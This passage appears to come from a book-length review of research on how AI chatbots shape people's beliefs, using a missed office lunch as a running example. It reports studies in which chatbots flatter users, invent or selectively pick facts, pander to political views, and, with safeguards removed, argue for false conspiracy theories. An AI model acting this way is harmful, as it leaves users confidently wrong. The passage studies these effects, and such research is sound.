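Independence matters just as much among people. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012) recount in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* how the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority vote becomes almost infallible as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is at least somewhat informed and judges independently. Francis Galton later found an example at a livestock fair in Plymouth, where about 800 people had each written a guess of an ox's weight on a ticket and handed it in privately. The average guess was more accurate than the winning one.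 Friends who all heard about the lunch from the employee and then discussed it with one another are much less independent than Galton's crowd.

### When a second person helps

Two people can still do better together than either could alone. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) measured this benefit in *Optimally interacting minds*, using a task with a known answer. Two participants each saw two very brief displays, each with six striped patches. One patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the others, and each participant privately chose the display they thought contained it. If their choices differed, they talked until they agreed on a joint answer. In most of the experiments, they then learned whether it was right.

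The researchers summarised each person's performance as a sensitivity, *s*, which is higher the more reliably the person detects small differences in contrast. They then compared the pair's sensitivity with the predictions of four models, which differ in what the partners can tell each other. The last three columns below show each model's prediction for the pair when the better partner's sensitivity is 1.

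| What the partners share | Pair's sensitivity | Other partner equally sensitive | Half as sensitive | A fifth as sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their choices, with a coin toss if they differ | (s1 + s2)/2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Their choices, and they learn over time whom to trust | The larger of s1 and s2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| How confident each of them is | (s1 + s2)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
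| What each of them saw and, separately, how reliable it is | √(s1² + s2²) | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

The confidence model fitted the results best. It assumes that each person's impression is the true difference in contrast plus random noise, with less noise in people who have higher sensitivity. A person's confidence is their impression divided by the typical size of their noise. If the partners add their confidences and go with the total, the true difference counts in proportion to s1 + s2. After the division, each person's noise has a typical size of 1, and two independent noises of size 1 add up to a noise of size √2. The pair's sensitivity is therefore (s1 + s2)/√2.

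By this formula, two equally good partners are about 41% more sensitive together than alone. The benefit disappears when the weaker partner's sensitivity is about 41% of the stronger's (exactly √2 − 1), and below that, the pair does worse than its better member would alone. Bahrami and colleagues explain in the later paper that this happens because confidence combines how strong an impression was with how reliable it was. A listener who hears "I'm fairly sure" can't separate the two, so they give a poor observer too much weight.

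In the first experiment, 15 pairs with similar sensitivities outperformed their better members, as the confidence model predicts. In the second, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one or both partners' displays. Eleven pairs still benefited when both displays were equally noisy, but not when only one was. In most cases where the weaker partner fell below the 40% mark, the pair did worse than its better member.

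Two more experiments tested which parts of the procedure mattered. In one, pairs who could see each other's choices but couldn't talk did no better than their better member, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. In the other, pairs did benefit from talking, even though they never learned the right answer. This is encouraging for conversations about other people's motives, where the speakers may never learn the right answer.

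The partners discussed a trial only when they disagreed. When they agreed, the pair's answer was the one each had already given, so every improvement over the better partner came from a disagreement. A partner who always agreed could not have made anyone more accurate. If that partner also echoed the speaker's confidence, and the speaker added it to their own, the speaker's confidence would double with no gain in accuracy. A partner who knew nothing but sounded sure would make the pair less accurate than the speaker alone. When the partner's sensitivity (s2) is zero, the pair's sensitivity falls to 71% of the speaker's.

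It is uncertain how far this result extends beyond judging faint patches on a screen. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* appears to extend it by fitting the same formula to pairs' decisions, but that task is also very different from a conversation about office politics. Bahrami and colleagues leave open whether the 40% limit applies to other kinds of joint decision. The participants also had no reason to misstate their confidence, whereas a friend who wants to be supportive does.

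### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

A single misjudged reply does little damage, but people who spend weeks talking to a chatbot receive thousands of replies. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a computer simulation to study how the errors could add up. Their simulated user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and follows Bayes' rule perfectly. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

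1. The user states an opinion, picked at random according to what they currently believe. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe will say so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two facts that bear on the question, which the user can't see.
3. The chatbot reports one claim. With a probability called π, it picks the claim that best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to make the claim up. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
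4. The user updates their belief, and the next round begins.

The user starts out 50% sure of each answer. Each fact points towards the truth 60% of the time and away from it 40% of the time, so a truthfully reported fact, picked at random, has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A user who trusts the chatbot needs to hear 12 more claims for an answer than against it to become 99% sure of it. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false answer at some point.

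This hardly ever happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often once 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when all of them were. In that last case, the replies contain no information about vaccines, and users become certain of whichever opinion they voiced first.

The simulated chatbot isn't designed to persuade users of any particular view. A user who happens to get a few claims against vaccines becomes more likely to express doubts about vaccines, and the chatbot then supports those doubts. To check that this loop, and not just the false claims, was making users sure of the false answer, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random. Its users sometimes became sure of the false answer too, but significantly less often at every value of π above zero.

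### Why true statements and warnings don't fully solve the problem

Preventing a chatbot from making things up may not stop it from misleading users. Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that could report only true facts but still chose the more flattering of two facts. It misled fewer simulated users, but the number still rose as the chatbot flattered them more often.

Suppose vaccines are safe and the user says they are dangerous. Under the simulation's settings, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the chatbot's two facts supports the user, and a fully sycophantic chatbot always reports such a fact when it has one. The user would see a supporting fact 84% of the time if they were right and 64% of the time if they were wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. The user assumes the facts are chosen at random, so they treat the ratio as 1.5. They also give too little weight to the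 rare fact that goes against them, cutting their odds by only a third when they should cut them by more than half.

Another remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues gave a second kind of user an accurate understanding of how the chatbot works, except for the value of π, which the user had to work out from the replies. These users went wrong much less often. But when the chatbot could invent claims, they still went wrong significantly more often at values of π from 0.1 to 0.5 than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5, the flattery became so obvious that they stopped believing the chatbot. When the chatbot could state only true facts, the warned users went wrong more often than when it could invent claims, probably because a biased selection of true facts is harder to notice.

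A similar result in economics, called Bayesian persuasion, shows that a prosecutor who chooses which evidence to gather can get more convictions even from a judge who knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose chat transcripts show that they came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept spiralling. The warning labels in the experiment described earlier didn't reduce a flattering chatbot's influence either.

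However, the result for warned users is easy to overstate, because they understand the chatbot correctly and a standard theorem in probability limits how often such a reasoner can be badly wrong. They can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the values of π they consider possible. Sycophancy can raise the rate at some values of π, but it can't make these users badly calibrated overall. Users who trust the chatbot have no such protection. They are "ideal" only in that they do the arithmetic correctly, and they start from a false belief about where their evidence comes from, which causes most of the harm. Even so, Chandra and colleagues point out that a small increase in risk could affect a great many people when a product has a billion users.

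Two other assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that the user learns about the world only from the chatbot. Real people also read the news and talk to other people. If a user who was 99% sure of something heard objections from three independent friends like the one in the earlier example, their confidence should drop to 79%. Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot, but that limit holds only for people who have no other source of information.

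The second is the value of π, which Chandra and colleagues put at 50 to 70% for leading models, based on a test by Fanous and colleagues on mathematical and medical questions. According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, that test found sycophancy in 58% of cases, but this figure includes cases in which the user was right to disagree. Batista and Griffiths (2026) report in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that models gave up a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. The test also used older models, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro. The exact settings matter less. Chandra and colleagues say that changing the user's starting belief or the 99% threshold alters how many users go wrong but not the overall pattern.

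### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths studied a related problem with a mathematical model, which they then tested on people. In the model, a user forms a hypothesis from some initial evidence and tells the chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot would supply examples from the real world regardless of the hypothesis, and the user would approach the truth as these accumulated. A sycophantic chatbot instead supplies examples of what the world would look like if the hypothesis were true, and the user mistakes them for unbiased evidence.

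Mathematically, the chatbot's examples do not change the average share of users who pick the right hypothesis. If 10% would have picked it before the conversation, 10% will pick it afterwards. But each user keeps seeing examples that fit their own hypothesis and becomes more and more certain of it. Calibration worsens because users grow more confident without becoming more accurate on average.

Users in this model don't want to be flattered and don't favour evidence for their own side. The result depends on them mistakenly believing that the examples are unbiased, as Chandra and colleagues' trusting users also do. It also depends on the chatbot never supplying an example from the real world, whereas Chandra and colleagues varied how often their chatbot did so.

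The experiment used a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 number game, in which players see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to work out the rule behind them. Here the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Most people think of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. The 557 participants played three rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. In each round they saw a sequence, stated their best guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct.

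The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences. For someone who guessed "goes up by two", a confirming sequence might be 8, 10, 12 and a disconfirming one 2, 8, 14, both of which fit the true rule.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
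| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth version, whose instructions were to make participants feel intelligent and correct, led 11.8% of them to the rule.

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. About 94% of the people who used it ended with the wrong rule, yet on average they were more confident than when they started. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they rightly became less confident.

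Random sequences also worked better than deliberately contradictory ones. This is consistent with likelihood ratios, since the replies of a chatbot designed to contradict the user, like those of a flatterer, depend on the user's opinion rather than on the facts. The difference between contradicting and confirming sequences was not statistically significant for finding the rule, but it was large for confidence.

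More people dropped out of the random condition than the others. About 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming sequences. People who were stuck may have been the most likely to leave, which could have inflated the 29.5% success rate. But even if all the dropouts had failed, about a quarter of the group would have found the rule.

It is less clear that the ordinary chatbot was being sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths suggest several explanations, including that it took the guess as a request for examples that fit. A teacher who hears "goes up by two" might also reply with 8, 10, 12 to check what the pupil means. The experiment had no group that played without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was worse than working alone. People also have little invested in a rule about even numbers. Batista and Griffiths note that people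 may hold on to their political or social beliefs more firmly, but that chatbots may also be more careful not to offend them on those subjects.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot moderated people's choices. They suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. If everyone knows that an assistant exaggerates by a fixed amount, they can correct for it and the exaggeration does no harm. On this account, sycophancy misleads people who don't expect it, or who meet more of it than they are used to. Consistent with this, choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less.

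The theories therefore disagree mainly about how well users understand what they are talking to, which may well vary from person to person. An average improvement over 1,500 participants is also compatible with a few people ending up badly mistaken, particularly because the chats lasted four minutes at most and each covered a single decision. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, conversations that began identically ended with some users certain of the truth and others certain of the opposite.

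### Political certainty and self-regard

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people, on topics about which people do have firm opinions. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that validated their views, one that questioned them, or one that had no special instructions. The rest talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

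The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones did the opposite. Iyer reports that validation raised extremity by 2.7 percentage points and certainty by 4.0, and disagreement lowered extremity by 2.3 points relative to the conversation about pets. These changes are small, but they followed a single brief chat. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. The researchers had not expected this, but it fits Conlon and Schwardmann's results.

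The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tried to separate the effect of agreement from that of evidence. Some chatbots presented facts for or against the participant's view, while others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots presented facts, the validating ones left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable ones did, but there was no such difference when they gave no facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

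This result supports the worry about a chatbot that tells only flattering truths. It fits less well with the idea, from research on shared reality, that a listener's agreement alone makes a belief feel true. But political attitudes may be an unusually hard test of that idea, since most people have already met many others who share their opinion on abortion. By contrast, the employee's suspicion about the lunch is a day old, and perhaps nobody else has confirmed it yet.

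It is hard to say whether greater certainty about gun control is overconfidence, because much of the disagreement is about values. A second finding is easier to interpret. After talking with a validating chatbot, people were more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A few minutes of agreement about gun control or immigration gives almost no evidence of how empathetic someone is, so they had little reason to rate themselves higher. If the same thing happens in conversations about personal conflicts, the employee could come away with a higher opinion of themselves as well as a lower one of their colleagues.

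Participants also considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. This counts against the theory that users discount flattery, because people can't correct for a bias they don't see. They will also tend to give the most weight to agreement from validating chatbots, even though it is the weakest evidence.

### A simulated conversation about a missed lunch

In all of these studies, the chatbot influences the user, and Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) add in *Technological folie à deux* that the influence also runs the other way. A *folie à deux* is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Dohnány and colleagues argue that something similar can happen with a chatbot because its replies depend on the conversation so far. A suspicious message makes a suspicious reply more likely, which may make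 the user more suspicious.

They illustrated this with a simulation that uses the same situation as our example. The user opened each conversation by saying, "I noticed my team didn't invite me to lunch yesterday", and asking whether the team was trying to exclude them. One copy of the model GPT-4o-mini played the user and was told how paranoid to be. Another copy played the chatbot, in one of six personas that ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking open questions. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

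In 300 conversations of ten turns each, each side's paranoia predicted the other's in the next message. The coefficient was 0.37 from chatbot to user and 0.45 from user to chatbot, after the researchers accounted for the pairing of personas, the stage of the conversation and the same speaker's earlier paranoia. So the chatbot responded to the user at least as strongly as the user responded to the chatbot. A friend can also get carried away by a story, but has time away from the conversation to sleep on it and talk to other people.

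The simulation can't show how often this happens to real people. The researchers chose how many of the simulated users would be paranoid and how many of the chatbots would encourage them, so the share of conversations that escalated reflects those choices. No human took part, and a language model told to act paranoid may follow its partner's lead much more or much less readily than a person would. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users limit what the study can show about human thinking, and that nobody knows how common the process is, among people with mental illness or anyone else. The result is better evidence about how the chatbot responds, at least for GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed.

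Like the Chail case, other reports of real cases suggest that the problem can be serious, but they don't show how common it is. Two of the psychiatrists on the team have seen similar patterns in their own patients in UK clinics, and Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases collected by a group called the Human Line Project. Some of those affected will never have reported it, and some would have developed delusions without a chatbot.

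*Characterizing the spiral*, a review of AI-associated delusions, cites research by Moore and colleagues on actual conversations, which tended to last longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. The endorsement may have kept people talking, or people with stronger delusions may have talked for longer and given the chatbot more to endorse. To estimate how often chatbots cause delusions, researchers would need to follow a representative group of people from before they started using one and compare them with similar people who don't use one.

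## When AI conversation corrects false beliefs

A chatbot that always agrees can make people more certain of a false belief, but developers and researchers can also instruct one to disagree. Since 2024, researchers have used language models to argue against people's existing beliefs, and participants have changed their minds more than earlier attempts at correction suggested they would.

Most of this work is about conspiracy theories, which claim that several people secretly coordinated to make something happen. The employee's suspicion that four colleagues arranged to slip off to lunch is a small, private conspiracy theory.

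### Arguing with people who believe in conspiracies

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who leaned towards believing their theory in the study.

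Some participants then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo in three-round conversations that averaged about eight minutes. The model's prompt included their reasons for believing the theory and instructions to talk them out of it. The other participants discussed an unrelated topic with the model. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than among those who hadn't, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. Both are drops of about 20% from people's initial belief. The researchers followed up with the first group after 10 days and after two months, and belief had not significantly changed since the end of the conversation. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

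The conversations also reduced belief in theories about the 2020 US election and the COVID-19 pandemic. They had less effect on people who called their theory extremely important to how they saw the world, but even their belief fell by about 6 points. The model seems to have persuaded people without misleading them. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

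Most participants still believed their theory afterwards, though less firmly. The published percentages imply that the average rating in the first study fell from about 82 to about 65. If we treat the ratings as probabilities and the theories as false, people were still very overconfident. About 27% of participants ended up below 50, compared with 2% of the control group.

In 2026, *Science*, which had published the article, issued a formal warning about it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had not screened participants exactly as the article described, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported the problems to the journal themselves. In the corrected data, which Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted in September 2026, the main analyses cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190. The drop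 is still about 20% and remains after two months, though the exact figures above come from the original article. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two of their own experiments.

*Just the facts*, by the same team, tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people to find out what made it effective. Most of the changes made little difference. But the effect disappeared when the model had to persuade people without giving counterevidence, according to a summary by Rani and colleagues, whose own experiment is described below.

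Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. Conversations in which an AI checked each person's own claims reduced their confidence in those claims more than simply telling them the claims were incorrect. Also tailoring the arguments to people's values made no significant difference. This agrees with Rathje and colleagues' finding that validating and disagreeable chatbots affected political attitudes differently only when they presented facts.

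### Does the correction have to come from a person?

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters who people think is correcting them. Of their 955 participants, 506 described a conspiracy theory and 449 described some other belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. GPT-4o then argued against the belief over two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert, and also varied whether the model wrote in a more human style.

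Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, or about 12%, and the other beliefs weakened by 5 points, or about 6%. Neither the label nor the writing style had a detectable effect, just as the label had no detectable effect on advice about personal conflicts. The 12% drop is smaller than the 20% drop in the 2024 article, but the participants came from a recruitment company whose members tend to be less attentive. Costello and colleagues had found an 11-point drop in a separate sample from the same company.

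People may not have believed the "expert" was human. In their comments afterwards, 45% of those who were told they were talking to an expert clearly described a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The label still made no difference when the researchers left out those who suspected an AI.

So correction doesn't seem to need a human source, at least for beliefs about public matters. If it did, the expert should have persuaded people more. Boissin and colleagues conclude that a real expert who presented the same facts as calmly would do just as well, but that few people could recall so many facts on demand.

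However, GPT-4o wrote every reply, and the experiment varied only what people believed about the source. The supposed expert was a stranger whose opinion of the participant would have no consequences after the chat. The experiment therefore doesn't test the effect of a friend remembering the employee's last feud or a colleague turning colder. It does suggest that when a colleague corrects the employee's story, the correction is valuable mainly because the colleague was there, not because the colleague is human.

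The experiments also bear on whether talking works better than an anonymous note with the same facts. In two experiments on recent news events, described below, a conversation with an AI reduced belief by about 6 points more than a written list of the known facts. The comparison is imperfect because the AI could choose different facts for each person and was instructed to persuade, while everyone got the same list. But a conversation, unlike a note, can respond to a person's own reasons.

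### A corrected belief is not a better-calibrated believer

Suppose someone believes ten false theories, each with 80% confidence, and an AI talks them down to 20% on one of them. Their confidence in that theory is now much more accurate, but their average confidence across all ten has only fallen from 80% to 74%. To become well calibrated, they would have to get better at judging claims that nobody has corrected for them.

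Correcting one false belief may also weaken others. In the 2024 experiment, belief in 15 other popular conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points among people who had discussed their own theory. They may have learned to spot weak evidence, or they may have become more suspicious of anything that sounded like a conspiracy theory. That suspicion would help them reject false theories but would also make them doubt the occasional true one.

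*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether people learn to judge claims for themselves. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether captioned news photographs were real or AI-generated. In each session, participants first judged four items alone, then discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and judged them again. The chatbot could search the web and tried to steer participants to the right answer. Finally, participants judged new items without help.

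| | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with alone on the same items | 21 points higher on average |
| Alone at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | 6.8 points lower (not statistically significant) |
| Alone on new items after using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | 15.3 points lower |

People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of their conversations with the chatbot, and those who started with the right one almost always kept it. But a month of these conversations did not make them better at judging items on their own. Their accuracy declined, almost entirely because they took fakes for real.

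It is less certain that the chatbot made people worse. The study had no group that did the same task for a month without AI, so participants may have become bored or tired. Their accuracy at the start of each session held up better than at the end, which is as consistent with tiredness as with dependence on the chatbot. Each person also judged only a few items per session, so the results would look similar if the later fakes happened to be harder. The safer conclusion is that people showed no sign of learning.

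Some participants thought they had learned from the AI. Rani and colleagues counted 18 who at first doubted that it was teaching them anything but came to trust it. One said in the last session that the AI had taught them to check whether several credible sources carried a story. The advice is sensible, but the group's results give no reason to think that people applied it. If people think they have a skill they lack, their calibration gets worse even as the chatbot corrects their individual mistakes.

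How the chatbot talked may matter. When it asked guiding questions more often, people tended to do worse during the conversation but better on their own afterwards. These are correlations, and the researchers tested about twenty conversational strategies, so some would have looked important by chance.

### Moving towards the centre

Another hopeful claim is that chatbots pull people's political views towards the centre. John Burn-Murdoch made it in "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite" (Financial Times, 28 March 2026), which Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes.

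According to a critical article in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch's analysis did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. He had language models play users, some with opinions taken from survey data, and discuss politics with leading chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's position.

This formula moves everyone 20% of the way towards the chatbot's position. On a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), a user at 10 who talks to a chatbot at 5 ends up at 9, and a user at 0 ends up at 1. The analysis may show where the chatbots stand, but the 20% is an assumption. UnHerd points out that the study cited to support it tested models that researchers had told to persuade people, which most chatbots are not trying to do.

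In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) measured how people's opinions changed after 4,088 Americans either discussed policy proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, or chatted about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade. The researchers compared the changes in opinion with those in James Fishkin's deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens discuss balanced materials in small groups and question experts.

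After people talked with AI, their opinions moved on average in the same direction as opinions had in the polls, but this didn't happen among people who talked about travel. This is good evidence that an ordinary assistant can inform people as well as flatter them.

But people's opinions did not move closer together after conversations with AI. The gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed, whereas it narrowed by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale in the polls. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than among people who talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that people may have heard what they wanted to hear more often from the models than they would have from opponents in a discussion group, but did not test this.

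*AI Pandering* reports evidence for this suspicion. In the study, language models posed as users with various political outlooks and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with chatbots. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on who seemed to be asking. These users were also simulated, but that matters less here because the study measured the chatbots' behaviour, not people's reactions.

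Even if chatbots did make people more moderate, that would not make them more accurate. Suppose crime in a city has doubled, and one resident believes this while another believes it has halved. A chatbot that persuades both that crime has stayed the same makes them more moderate, but the first resident was right before and is now wrong. A view that is moderate in one country or decade can also be extreme in another.

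Beliefs can become both more moderate and more accurate, as they did when people discussed practical decisions with the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. But researchers have to measure accuracy separately from moderation. The employee who comes to think that two of the four colleagues meant to leave them behind has reached a compromise between the friendly and hostile explanations, and that compromise may well be less likely than either.

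### The same skill works for falsehoods

If AI could persuade people only of true things, being persuaded by it would probably make their beliefs more accurate. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can also persuade people of false things, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers told a model to argue either for it or against it. Almost all of the theories were false. In most versions, the model was allowed to lie.

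| Model | Change in belief after the model argued for the theory | Change in belief after the model argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o was not instructed to be accurate, it could raise belief about as much as it could lower it. Someone who started at 55 would end up at about 69 or 43, depending on GPT-4o's instructions. In that situation, people can infer very little about whether an AI is right from finding it convincing.

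Participants couldn't easily tell when they were being misled. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, more informative and no more biased than the arguments against them. They also found the model that argued for their theory more collaborative, perhaps because it encouraged a suspicion they already partly held.

Safeguards helped a good deal. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14 points even when the researchers told it to raise belief. When they told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting theories but stayed about as effective at debunking them. Its remaining power to promote them came partly from true facts presented without context, the same weakness that Chandra and colleagues found in their simulation.

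The researchers also corrected everyone they had misled, using a second conversation that explained the first AI's deception and rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell to about 6 points below where it had started. This shows that people can recover if somebody corrects them, but not that they usually would, because a real deceiver would not offer a correction.

In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory changed what people were willing to post much more than arguments for it did, even though the effects on private belief were similar. The researchers suggest that people are careful about sharing claims that might be false because doing so could harm their reputation. If so, the prospect of disapproval gives people some protection against what an AI has led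 them to believe, but only when they are about to say it in public, so it doesn't protect the employee who tells only the assistant.

### Would this work for the lunch?

In the conspiracy experiments, researchers had told the AI to disagree, the claims were about public events, and participants had agreed to take part, usually for pay. These conditions don't apply to an employee who opens an assistant after a bad day at work.

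The assistant has no instructions to argue with the employee, and assistants rarely object to what users have done unless told to. They are better at resisting false claims about plain facts. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which a user kept insisting on something false, such as that a square has five sides. The share of replies that accepted the claim ranged from 0.08% to 12.3%, depending on the model. The best models almost never gave in, but their training covers facts like the number of sides on a square, not what happened at the employee's lunch.

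The closest evidence comes from events about which little was known. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited people who held conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump 3 to 11 days after it happened in July 2024. They did the same 6 to 8 days after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The first experiment had 472 participants and the second had 1,042. Belief fell by about 7 points more after a debunking conversation than after a chat about something else.

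Almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump. The model relied less on evidence and reasoning than it did with older theories. It more often urged caution, asked open questions such as what evidence would count against the person's suspicion, and recommended credible sources. An assistant could do all of this for the employee.

There is some evidence that the effect carried over to later events. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months after the first, people who had been in the debunking conversations were about half as likely as the others to think the truth would stay hidden. But in the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no significant effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

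Even in the Trump case, the AI had news reports to work from, and the researchers had good reason to think most of the theories were false. Workplace suspicions are different, because colleagues do sometimes leave people out on purpose. If an assistant casts doubt on every suspicion it hears, it will talk some people out of true beliefs.

That might still improve calibration. Suppose that, of the employees who are 95% sure their colleagues left them out on purpose, only 60% are right. If an assistant lowered everyone's confidence to 88%, they would be better calibrated as a group. But it wouldn't show which of them were right, since it would have said the same to all of them. And if 95% of them were right, the same assistant would make them underconfident.

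It's also unclear how many people would finish a conversation that challenges their beliefs. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, more than 40% of participants left before the end, whichever label they saw. People at home can close the chat or ask for a different opinion. But those who stay don't seem to resent being challenged. In the first experiment on promoting conspiracies, people whose theory the AI had argued against trusted AI slightly more afterwards.

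The employee also has more at stake than someone who doubts the official account of an assassination. If the colleagues meant no harm, the employee may have to admit to having been unfair to them, or to having turned down three invitations. Some of the successful conversations concerned beliefs close to people's identities, such as the antisemitic theories in Rabb, Levontin and colleagues' *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, but participants could give up these theories without having to apologise to a colleague.

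To test whether AI can correct this kind of belief, researchers would need disputes in which both sides had privately recorded what they meant at the time. One person from each dispute could then discuss it with an assistant, a friend or nobody, and the researchers could compare how accurately each group guessed what the other person had meant. Outside an experiment, the four colleagues are the only credible sources on the lunch, so an assistant that gave the same advice as in the Trump conversations would tell the employee to ask them.

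## Whether AI can tell people what others find acceptable

Asking the colleagues is also risky, because they might find the question needy or accusing. The employee may first want to know how people would take it. An assistant has never met these four people, but it might give a good answer about whether office workers generally think it reasonable to ask about a missed lunch, because language models learn from text in which many people complain about, defend and apologise for this kind of thing.

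### Three kinds of norm

The word "norm" covers several things, which can conflict. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990), a study of littering, separated what most people do, which psychologists call a descriptive norm, from what most people approve of, which they call an injunctive norm. On a street covered with rubbish, a passer-by can see that many people litter there and still be fairly sure that most people disapprove.

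A metanorm concerns how people respond when someone breaks a norm. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) point out that metanorms, like norms, can be descriptive (what onlookers would do) or injunctive (what they should do). Participants in their study expected onlookers to gossip about someone who broke a norm, but did not think onlookers should.

The employee could be wrong about any of these:

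- The descriptive norm is whether people in this office usually invite everyone to lunch.
- The injunctive norm is whether they think they should.
- The metanorm is what they would do about someone who posted a pointed message in the group chat. They might ignore it, talk about it behind the employee's back, or object to it openly.

### How people learn norms from talk, and misjudge them

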